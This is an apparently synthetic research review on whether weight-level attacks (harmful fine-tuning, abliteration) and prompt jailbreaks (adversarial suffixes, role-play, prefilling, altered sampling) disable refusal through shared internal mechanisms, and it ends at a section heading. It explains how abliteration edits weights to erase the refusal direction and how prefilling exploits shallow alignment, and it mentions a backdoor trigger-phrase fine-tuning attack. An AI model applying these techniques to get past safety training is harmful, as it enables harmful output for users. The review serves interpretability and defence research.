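# Do Fine-Tuning Attacks and Prompt Jailbreaks Work by the Same Internal Mechanism?

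## The attacks, the refusal process and what counts as a shared mechanism

A jailbreak is an attack that makes a language model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. Developers first train a chat model to predict text, then train it to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. This later safety training is easy to undo. Someone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) can change them until the model stops refusing, and someone who can only send it prompts can often find wording that gets past its refusals. Both attacks get the model to answer harmful requests, but they may do so through different internal mechanisms. If so, a defence designed against one may do little against the other.

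### Weight-level and prompt-level attacks

A weight-level attack changes the model's parameters through further training or direct editing, while a prompt-level attack changes only the text the model reads.

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. In the supervised version, the attacker trains the model to imitate compliant answers. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) did this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model chosen for its extensive safety training. GPT-4 graded harmfulness on a five-point scale, and ten examples raised the model's average score from nearly 1 to about 4.5. Ten examples that gave the model a new identity raised it about as much. The reinforcement-learning version, which *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares with the supervised one, needs no example answers. The model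 writes its own, a second model scores them by how badly they violate a safety policy, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Abliteration, the other main weight-level attack, involves no training. The attacker edits the weights so that the model can no longer write one particular signal, described below.

Some prompt jailbreaks add an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. The suffix is a string, usually one that looks like gibberish, optimised to make the model comply. Role-play attacks wrap the request in a persona or a fictional frame, and persuasion attacks reword it to sound reasonable. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there.

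Unlike the other prompt-level attacks, prefilling cannot change what the model computes while reading the request. It places words in the reply, and a chat model's computation at each token (a word or piece of a word) draws only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix or a role-play frame is part of the prompt, so it can change how the model processes the request. Fine-tuning can change the computation at any token.

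### The refusal direction

Most of the evidence about these attacks comes from the residual stream. This is the vector that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, keeps for each token. It has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Each layer adds two updates to the vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a small network called an MLP, which transforms the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the vector, later layers can use whatever an early layer added unless another update cancels it.

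Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether refusal corresponds to one direction in this space. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the user's request and hand over to the model's answer. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

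r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

and divided r by its own length, so that only the direction remained. Doing this at every layer and every template token gives many candidates. They kept the one that, on separate prompts, best removed refusal when erased and best caused it when added, while disturbing the model's other behaviour least.

Erasing the direction means subtracting from each residual vector x its component along r, giving x′ = x − r(rᵀx). Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the direction erased they refused far fewer and gave harmful answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

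The same erasure works as a permanent edit. Everything in the residual stream is a sum of what certain matrices write into it: the embedding matrix at the start, then the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. Replace each such matrix W with

W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. Because r has length 1, rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = 0, so nothing the new matrix writes has any component along r. If no write has such a component, neither does the sum. The edited model behaves exactly as the original does under erasure. This is abliteration.

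"Stops refusal" is roughly right, though the size of the effect varies. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate (the share of requests with which a model complies) for the edited Llama-2 7B was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (79.2% with it, 74.8% without). *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replicated the edit and reduced refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The edit did little other damage. Most general-ability scores stayed within the margin of error, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, dropped consistently.

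Abliteration changes a model's weights, but by construction its only effect is to remove the activations' component along the "refusal direction". Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix suppressed the same component in one small Qwen model. The division between weight-level and prompt-level attacks therefore describes the attacker's access but leaves open which internal mechanism fails. Arditi and colleagues also caution that "refusal direction" is a functional label, since the vector might represent "harm" or "danger", and that their result may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

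### One direction or several

Since that paper appeared, researchers have disputed whether refusal has a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent instead of averaging to search for vectors that trigger refusal when added, remove it when erased, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They found cones of such vectors. A cone is the set of all combinations of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights, and nearly any vector in these cones controlled refusal to some degree. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, though the weakest vectors in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions.

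Several refusal directions could still be part of one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers, because the layers in between are non-linear. They therefore used a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if erasing either one leaves the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together kept raising the attack success rate, and from four directions on it exceeded the rate achieved by erasing the averaged direction.

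This is good evidence that refusal can be controlled through more than one direction. It is weaker evidence that models ordinarily rely on all of them, because the directions were found by optimisation and all trained towards the same target answers. A suffix can suppress one of the independent directions, but it was optimised to do so and succeeded on 36% of requests.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. Adding any of the eleven raised refusals by a similar amount, on both harmful and harmless prompts, but the style of the refusals varied. The similar rise is less surprising given that the models refused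 almost everything at the strengths used in the main results. When a single category's direction was erased from Qwen-7B-Chat, the model answered between about 1% and 74% of the prompts it had previously refused, depending on the category. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven made it answer 87%. Joad and colleagues infer a shared core of refusal features with a long tail of specialised ones.

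The most recent study, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), narrows the disagreement. It defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably both causes and suppresses a behaviour, with further directions adding little. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and three extraction methods yielded distinct directions that each worked about equally well. For refusals that come from an instruction to decline everything, even five directions were too few. The study covers two small models and 50 prompts per condition, so it is not conclusive, but it fits the earlier findings.

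Most studies measure one averaged direction, which could make comparisons between attacks misleading. An attack that works through an independent direction could make refusal fail while that measurement stays high. A reader might then conclude that the attack had bypassed the refusal signal, when it had only suppressed a part of the signal that the study did not measure.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

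Leong and colleagues divide refusal into three stages: the model recognises that the request is harmful, begins a refusal ("Sorry, I cannot..."), and completes it without slipping into harmful content. They treat the opening words as a separate stage because earlier work found that changing a model's initial tone is an especially effective way to jailbreak it.

They traced the early part of this process with activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run to see whether the behaviour changes. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one that differed by a few words. They then copied a residual vector from the harmful run into the harmless run, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far this moved the model towards "Sorry" and away from "Sure". In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the information about harm reached the start of the closing template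 tokens at around layer 10 and the final token of the prompt at around layer 14. In later layers it became a refusal signal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that recognizing harm and refusing have separate directions. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the template that follows it. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused. The harmfulness direction is the difference of means at the earlier position, and on Llama-2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1.

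Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would distinguish them. They appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now took the requests to be harmful. Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answers at "No", presumably because "No" is a kind of refusal. This is the strongest evidence that the two directions are separate, because the two interventions had opposite effects on the same question and the result doesn't rely on geometry alone.

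Other models show a similar split, though its location varies. *HARC* (2026) found the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and reports the same general structure in five model families. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) located harm detection in the middle layers, where the signal was weak. The change accompanying a refusal was nearly perpendicular to that signal and grew steadily towards the late layers. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied when moral representations and the refusal direction form, using OLMo-3 because its developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. The model's representation of moral content was in place by the end of pretraining. The refusal direction formed largely in later training, and its cosine with its nearest precursor was only 0.155. Erasing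 it cut the refusal rate on the test prompts from 0.25 to zero and left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged. However, the causal analysis of what refusal depends on covers only OLMo-3, and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to draw on broader moral content when refusing.

So an attack could leave a model's recognition of harm intact and still stop it from refusing. Prefilling seems well suited to this. It supplies the opening words of the response, so whatever the model detected about the request can't affect them.

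### Four senses of "the same mechanism"

Two attacks might share a mechanism in at least four senses, and evidence for one is often presented as though it settled the others.

Fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks might change the same internal variable, for instance by both lowering the projection onto the refusal direction. This sense of a shared mechanism is the easiest to measure, but it is also easy to read too much into. After any successful jailbreak the model is not about to refuse, so a variable that tracks whether it is about to refuse will be low near the end of the computation, however the attack worked. Zhao and colleagues raise this problem about jailbroken prompts that resemble harmless ones at the final template token, because the resemblance may only reflect that the model accepted both.

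The two kinds of attack might act at the same place, meaning the same layers, token positions or components. But two attacks can change the same variable at different places. Abliteration prevents every matrix in the network from writing along the refusal direction, whereas an adversarial suffix can only influence what attention passes from the prompt's tokens to later ones. Both can leave the projection onto the refusal direction low at the final token.

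The same repair, such as adding the refusal direction back or patching in activations from an unattacked run, might restore refusal after both attacks. This sense carries more weight because testing it requires intervening on the model. But as the yoga example shows, a large enough push along r makes even a healthy model refuse a harmless request. A repair that restores refusal after both attacks is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless the experimenter reports how large it was and how it affected responses to harmless prompts.

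Finally, the same defence might stop both kinds of attack. Developers care about this most, but it is the weakest evidence of a shared mechanism. A filter that blocks harmful finished answers would stop every attack in the list, even if no two of them had anything in common internally. A defence that stops only one kind is ambiguous evidence too, because an attacker who can retrain the model may train the defence away.

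Equal harmfulness doesn't establish any of the four. A harmfulness score grades only the output, and a failure at any stage of refusal produces the same compliant answer. The scores also cluster near the top of the scale, which hides differences between attacks. Leong and colleagues' two fine-tuned models both scored about 4.5, yet the signal marking harmful requests faded in the upper layers of one and survived in the other. In Kabir and Tiganj's study, three kinds of weight-level attack scored close to the maximum, but restoring the refusal direction repaired abliterated models well and supervised fine-tuned models hardly at all.

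### A toy example

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a model refuses whenever g·p is greater than 2, where p is the projection of its activations onto the refusal direction and g is the weight that later layers give to that projection. In the aligned model, g = 1 and a harmful request produces p = 4, so g·p = 4 and the model refuses.

Suppose an adversarial suffix lowers p to 1 without changing g, while fine-tuning leaves p at 4 and lowers g to 0.25. An abliterated model cannot write along the direction, so its p is 0. The last column shows g·p after an experimenter adds 3 to p.

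| Model | p | g | g·p | Behaviour | g·p after adding 3 to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 4 | 1 | 4 | refuses | 7 (refuses) |
| With suffix | 1 | 1 | 1 | complies | 4 (refuses) |
| Fine-tuned | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | complies | 1.75 (complies) |
| Abliterated | 0 | 1 | 0 | complies | 3 (refuses) |

The suffix and the fine-tuning give exactly the same product, so no measurement of behaviour could distinguish them, but testing repairs can. Adding 3 restores refusal under the suffix but not in the fine-tuned model, where resetting g to 1 would work. Resetting g does nothing under the suffix, because the suffix didn't change g. The abliterated model responds to repair as the prompt-attacked model does, even though its weights have changed.

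The result also depends on how much of the refusal direction the experimenter adds. Adding 5 would have made the fine-tuned model's product 2.25, and every model in the table would have refused. A study that reported only that "adding the refusal direction restored refusal in all cases" would then have missed the difference between the attacks. This difference also affects defences. A monitor that raises an alarm when p exceeds 2 would catch the harmful request in the fine-tuned model, where p is still 4, but miss it under the suffix attack.

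In real models, refusal has several usable directions, so p is more than one number, and g stands for the combined effect of many layers. The example also assumes that fine-tuning works by lowering g, which no one has shown to be true in general. Prefilling does not fit the table. At the end of the prompt, p is still 4 and g is still 1, so their product favours refusal as strongly as in the aligned model. But the attacker has already written the words that this product would have determined, so whether the model refuses now depends on what it does in the rest of the reply, which the example does not include.

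## Studies of how early in a reply refusal is decided

The strongest case for a single shared weakness is the argument that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, the part that prefilling replaces, and that the rest follows from how the reply began. If so, any attack that gets past the usual refusal opening would succeed, whether it works through the prompt or the weights. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, first made this argument in a June 2024 preprint. They call the condition shallow safety alignment.

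### Comparing a chat model with its base model

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues inserted openings like these into the replies of the corresponding base model, which had no safety training. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions with no inserted opening, 16.4% with "I cannot", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, the rates were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. In ordinary text a refusal usually continues as a refusal, and the base models had already learned that pattern.

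Safety training could therefore take a shortcut, teaching the model to open with a refusal and leaving the rest to what it learned earlier. To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues measured how far each chat model differs from its base model at every position in a harmful reply. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a harmful answer to each instruction. At position k of that answer, the chat model and the base model both read the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens, and each gave a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

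D(k) = Σ p_chat(v) · log [ p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D(k) is 0 when the models agree exactly. To take invented numbers, suppose only two tokens were possible, and the chat model gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 where the base model gave it 0.1. The divergence would be 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9), or about 1.76. Because both models read the same prewritten answer, D(k) at a late position measures how differently they behave once a reply has already gone wrong.

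For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. In the extreme case, training like this would make a model look safe without changing most of what it can write. The probability of a harmful reply h to a prompt x is

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

and training can bring the product to 0 through the first factor alone, leaving the second as high as 1.

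Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training would mainly affect the start of a reply. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer. And in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, based on the mathematics of training. A base model can easily predict the later words of a refusal. If it gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how sensitive the model's raw scores are to its weights. At ε = 0.01 the factor √(2ε) is about 0.14, so the model learns little from the later words and most of the learning happens at the start.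 The paper's data don't support an assumption this strong, though. The base models did become more confident after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At ε = 0.5 the factor is 1, and the bound no longer separates late positions from early ones. Their explanation is plausible, but the proof covers only an idealised case in which the model is nearly certain of the later words.

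The KL measurement also has no sign, as Qi and colleagues point out, so a large value doesn't show whether the chat model moved towards safer text. They cite earlier work in which the gap between chat and base models shrank over the course of the reply on text unrelated to safety, so some of the shrinking may be a general effect of fine-tuning.

### How the account covers four kinds of attack

The results of prefilling most directly fit the hypothesis that refusal is decided early in a reply. Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of the HEx-PHI instructions. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it complied with 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it complied with 57.0%.

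Adversarial suffixes also act on the opening of the reply, but through the prompt. The search for a suffix usually maximises the probability of an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is", rather than a complete harmful answer, because researchers found the opening easy to optimise. If safety training protects little beyond the opening, producing it is enough to get a harmful answer.

Altered sampling is an attack that changes neither the weights nor the prompt. The attacker generates many replies under different sampling settings, which control how often the model picks less likely tokens, and keeps the most harmful one. By chance, some replies don't open with a refusal. The attack worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions.

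Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples and tracked the loss, the gradients and the change in the model's predictions at each token position. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training answers, was highest at the first few tokens because safety training had made those tokens unlikely. The gradients were therefore largest there too, and after a few updates the model's predictions had moved furthest from the original at the same positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

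Qi and colleagues hypothesize that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal for a similar reason. Chat models learn to open helpful replies with set phrases, while many harmless datasets go straight to the answer, so the first tokens would again produce large gradients. Ten updates on a dataset of summaries raised the attack success rate to 22.1%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%.

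### Two fixes and the attacks they stopped

If shallow training causes these failures, deeper training should prevent them. Qi and colleagues' first fix was recovery training, in which they trained the chat model further on replies that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful, and its scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

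The second fix is a new loss for later fine-tuning, which protects the first tokens. At each position it multiplies the ordinary gradient by a weight

w = 2σ(βΔ)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Δ is the log-probability that the original model gave the training token, minus the log-probability that the model now gives it. Fine-tuning starts at Δ = 0, where w = 1 and learning proceeds normally. As the model comes to favour the token more than the original did, Δ falls below 0 and the weight shrinks, at a speed set by β. Suppose the token has become about seven times as likely as it was, so that Δ = −2. With β = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, w is about 0.04 and learning nearly stops. With β = 0.1, the value after the fifth token, w is still about 0.90.

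The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A dash means that Qi and colleagues report no test.

| Attack | Original model | Recovery training | Protected first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% | – |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% | – |
| Adversarial suffix (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% | – |
| Altered sampling (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
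| Fine-tuning on a new, obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a hidden trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% |

Recovery training helped against both kinds of attack, but less against harmful fine-tuning. It nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks and halved the success of suffix attacks, but after harmful fine-tuning, a model with recovery training still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. If both kinds of attack exploited a single weakness in the opening tokens, recovery training should have given more protection against fine-tuning. The result doesn't refute that hypothesis, because fine-tuning on complete harmful answers also trains the later positions that recovery training had strengthened.

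Recovery training raised the refusal rate under suffix attack from 34% to 81% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues attribute about 70% of the gain to replies that opened agreeably and then turned into refusals. In those cases the suffix still controlled the opening.

Qi and colleagues tested the second fix only against fine-tuning, and its design gives little reason to expect protection against other attacks. It keeps the model's predictions for the first tokens of a reply close to the original model's, and the original model was already vulnerable to prefilling. It also works only when the model's owner runs the fine-tuning, for example through a paid service, because an attacker with a copy of the weights can fine-tune with any loss.

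Within those limits, it is good evidence that the opening of a reply matters to fine-tuning attacks. With the weak setting at every position, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was 86.2%. With the strong setting at every position, it was 0.5%, but the model could hardly learn anything new. After training on maths problems, it scored 2.1%, compared with 41.7% with the ordinary loss. Strongly constraining only a handful of tokens gave most of the protection and interfered much less with learning. The fix also depended on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. Without that, the attack success rate was 29.1% after training on harmful examples and 69.6% after the identity attack. For the harmless summaries, the gradual start alone accounted for nearly all of the reduction, lowering the rate from 23.4% to 3.8% with the ordinary loss.

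### Failures that begin later in the reply

Recovery training protects roughly as far into the reply as the training examples reach. When Qi and colleagues trained with harmful openings of at most 5 tokens, prefill attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time with 5-token prefills and 41.8% of the time with 40-token prefills. When they trained with openings of up to 100 tokens, attacks with 160-token prefills succeeded 6.7% of the time.

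Recovery training protects the start of a reply better than the middle. Lyu and colleagues let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer and had the model continue. This succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. They then compared recovery training with extra training on plain refusals alone. With 25 harmful tokens, recovery training cut prefilling success from 75.3% to 3.8% and insertion success from 76.6% to 18.4%. Lyu and colleagues call this poor transfer, which seems harsh for a drop of that size, but insertion success rose to 34.3% with 100 inserted tokens. Training on insertions at varied points kept it at 5.9%.

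That training also reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5%, which supports the idea that prompt-level attacks exploit the same weakness in how the model generates its response. However, the baseline was the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, so some of the reduction may come from additional training on refusals.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that the depth of protection depends on the training method. It measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 for direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and 9.0 for a version that proceeds in stages. The staged models also resisted prefilling better.

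*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the request before answering. The model's divergence from an unaligned counterpart then spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. The paper presents this as removing the single point of attack that shallow training creates. But the same measurement suggests that an attacker who can write both the assessment and the decision into the reply might meet little resistance after them.

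### Why a shared failure point can have different causes

The KL curves describe the model's output at each token position, so they don't identify where in the network a change occurred. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so gradients from the first few reply tokens can also change how the model reads the user's request. A fine-tuned model that fails to refuse at its first token may have stopped recognising harm, stopped turning that recognition into a refusal signal, or stopped acting on the signal. Leong and colleagues found such a difference between two fine-tuned models. The models were about equally harmful, but the signal marking harmful requests survived in only one.

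The four attacks also affect the opening of a reply in different ways. Prefilling replaces the model's own opening, a suffix changes the computation that produces it, altered sampling picks an unlikely token without changing the model's probabilities, and fine-tuning changes those probabilities by changing the weights. Qi and colleagues don't claim that shallow training explains every vulnerability, and their measurements are consistent with the four attacks having different causes inside the network.

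In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that moves a phrase inviting the model to continue from inside the user's message to just after it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention block, support refusal and others support continuing the text. Multiplying the output of three refusal heads by five cut the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. These results suggest that an attack could produce the same compliant opening by weakening the refusal heads or by strengthening the continuation heads. Deng and colleagues tested only one kind of prompt-level attack, so their results don't establish which group fine-tuning affects.

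In prefilling attacks, the model's tendency to continue the text it is given seems important. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, traces the failure to refuse to the first half of the reply rather than to a single token, and finds the same tendency in a base model with no safety tuning.

A model can also carry information about harm deep in a reply without using it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into a partly written reply, then examined the activations at those tokens. These activations distinguished harmful from harmless replies more easily as the replies got longer. The ordinary tokens of the reply gave a much weaker signal. A chat model may therefore still represent the harm when its predictions drift back towards those of its base model.

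"Shallow" can also refer to how much computation a refusal needs. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off neurons that matter for reasoning in Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Mistral model, and found that safety did not depend on them. This result may help explain why simple attacks work, but it is separate from the claim about token positions.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which might give them time to reconsider a bad start. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activations, on the first thinking token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly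 chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer, so 0.5 is guessing. When they read the activations across the prompt instead, the signal was weak until near the end and then rose sharply.

Later thinking rarely changed whether the model refused. Ri and colleagues cut the thinking off at 20% of its length and sampled eight final answers from that point. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Switching thinking on or off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. Sentences that appeared to change the model's decision usually had no measurable effect on the answer.

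This resembles shallow alignment, but there are important differences. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusal depended heavily on particular opening words, and replacing them often removed it. In the reasoning models, a classifier given only the first word of the thinking did little better than guessing in most cases, so the information was in the activations. Also, a fifth of a long thinking trace can run to hundreds of tokens, whereas shallow alignment is only "a few tokens deep". A probe shows only that the outcome can be predicted from the activations, not that they cause it.

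*RAPO* (2026) argues that reasoning models comply with attack prompts because their thinking contains too little safety analysis, and trains them to match the amount of analysis to the risk. In Ri and colleagues' comparison, the method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 34.7%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 35.0%. On GPT-OSS-20B, both kinds of error increased. More safety reasoning can therefore change what a model does, but in these tests it mostly made the models more reluctant to answer, not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

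## Activation measurements under adversarial suffixes, role-play and persuasion

If fine-tuning attacks and prompt jailbreaks share a mechanism, prompt jailbreaks should share one with each other. Gibberish suffixes, fictional personas and polite justifications have little in common as text, but they could change the model's activations in the same way. Several research groups have tested this by measuring the residual stream near the end of the prompt, before the model writes its reply. They mostly find that successful attacks lower the refusal signal, but they disagree about whether the attacks also stop the model from recognising harm.

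### How a suffix lowers the refusal signal

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controls for the effect of adding any string at all. In each run they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and computed its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. They did the same for 128 harmless instructions as a baseline.

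The similarity was very high for the harmful instructions and stayed high with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions.

Arditi and colleagues then measured each attention head's and MLP block's direct contribution to the refusal signal by projecting its output onto the refusal direction. The contributions of the eight attention heads that contributed most on harmful instructions dropped sharply under the adversarial suffix.

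The heads' attention explains the drop. An attention head at the last token gives each prompt token a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and reads from each token in proportion to its weight. The eight heads normally focused on the harmful instruction, but the adversarial suffix drew their attention to its own tokens, leaving less for the instruction. The last token therefore received less of the information that would have led to a refusal.

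The random-suffix control makes this good evidence that the suffix suppresses the refusal direction in this model. Arditi and colleagues caution that one model and one suffix are not enough for a full explanation. They also note that their result contrasts with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, because a suffix could then weaken the refusal signal without changing the harmfulness signal.

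Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, examined attention heads in two larger models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their attacks included optimised suffixes, requests rewritten by another model, and long prompts filled with examples of compliance. They traced the refusal direction from a middle layer backwards through the network's matrices to score how far each earlier head's output pushes towards refusal. They then compared each head's scores on harmful requests with its scores on successful jailbreaks of the same requests.

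Under attack, about 20 attention heads in each model pushed less towards refusal, most of them in the first four layers. Nearly as many pushed harder towards refusal, mainly in layers 5 to 12. The words of the harmful request affected both groups about equally. The difference came from the attack text, which lowered the scores of the early heads and raised those of the later ones.

As a result, part of the refusal signal survived in the middle layers even when the jailbreak succeeded. Yin and colleagues call these signals robust, though the attacks weakened them. The average activation strength of the heads in those layers fell by 44% in Llama-2 (from 0.397 to 0.222) and by 28% in Llama-3 (from 0.0086 to 0.0062).

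To test whether the early heads matter, Yin and colleagues pushed their outputs away from refusal while the models read ordinary harmful requests. Doing this to eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Doing it to about 20 randomly chosen heads raised the rate to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few early heads is therefore enough to stop most refusals, though Yin and colleagues don't claim that real attacks work only this way.

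The sample also limits what the study can show about different attacks. From about 10,000 attack attempts, it includes only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the attacked version, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. The main results pool all the attack types, so the averages would hide any difference between the heads affected by suffixes and those affected by rewritten requests.

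### One steering vector against many jailbreaks

The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and analysed the 12 to 14 types that worked well on each. For each type j they computed a jailbreak vector:

v_j = mean over requests of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

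The activations come from a middle layer at the end of the user's instruction. If two types of jailbreak work in a similar way, the vectors computed from their activations should be similar, and subtracting one type's vector from the model's activations should also stop the other type.

Both predictions held. The cosine similarity between vectors was positive in every case and mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Ball and colleagues then took jailbreak prompts that had succeeded and subtracted one of these vectors from the residual stream at every token. The vector from optimised suffixes stopped every jailbreak, including role-play and fiction, in the test sets of the three models where they tried it. Across all vectors and models, at most about 14% of jailbreaks still worked on average. A random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% of them working, and some of those it seemed to stop had produced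 garbled answers.

The vectors also worked in reverse. Adding them while a model read plain harmful requests made it comply in 27% to 93% of cases, depending on the vector and the model, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

These results show that the vectors have something in common, and the refusal direction is the obvious candidate. A plain harmful request activates it and a successful jailbreak usually doesn't, so the difference between them should contain the refusal direction with a minus sign. Suppose that

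v_j = −a·r + s_j

where r is the refusal direction, a is a positive number and s_j is whatever is specific to jailbreak j. Subtracting v_j then adds a·r to the activations. As the yoga example showed, adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse almost anything, whatever caused it to comply. The vectors could therefore transfer between jailbreaks that lower the refusal signal in different ways.

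The transfer results cover only successful jailbreaks, so they don't show whether subtracting a vector also makes the model refuse harmless requests. In the final version of their paper, published at EACL in March 2026, Ball and colleagues still describe a common mechanism as a possibility.

### Whether the model still recognises harm under attack

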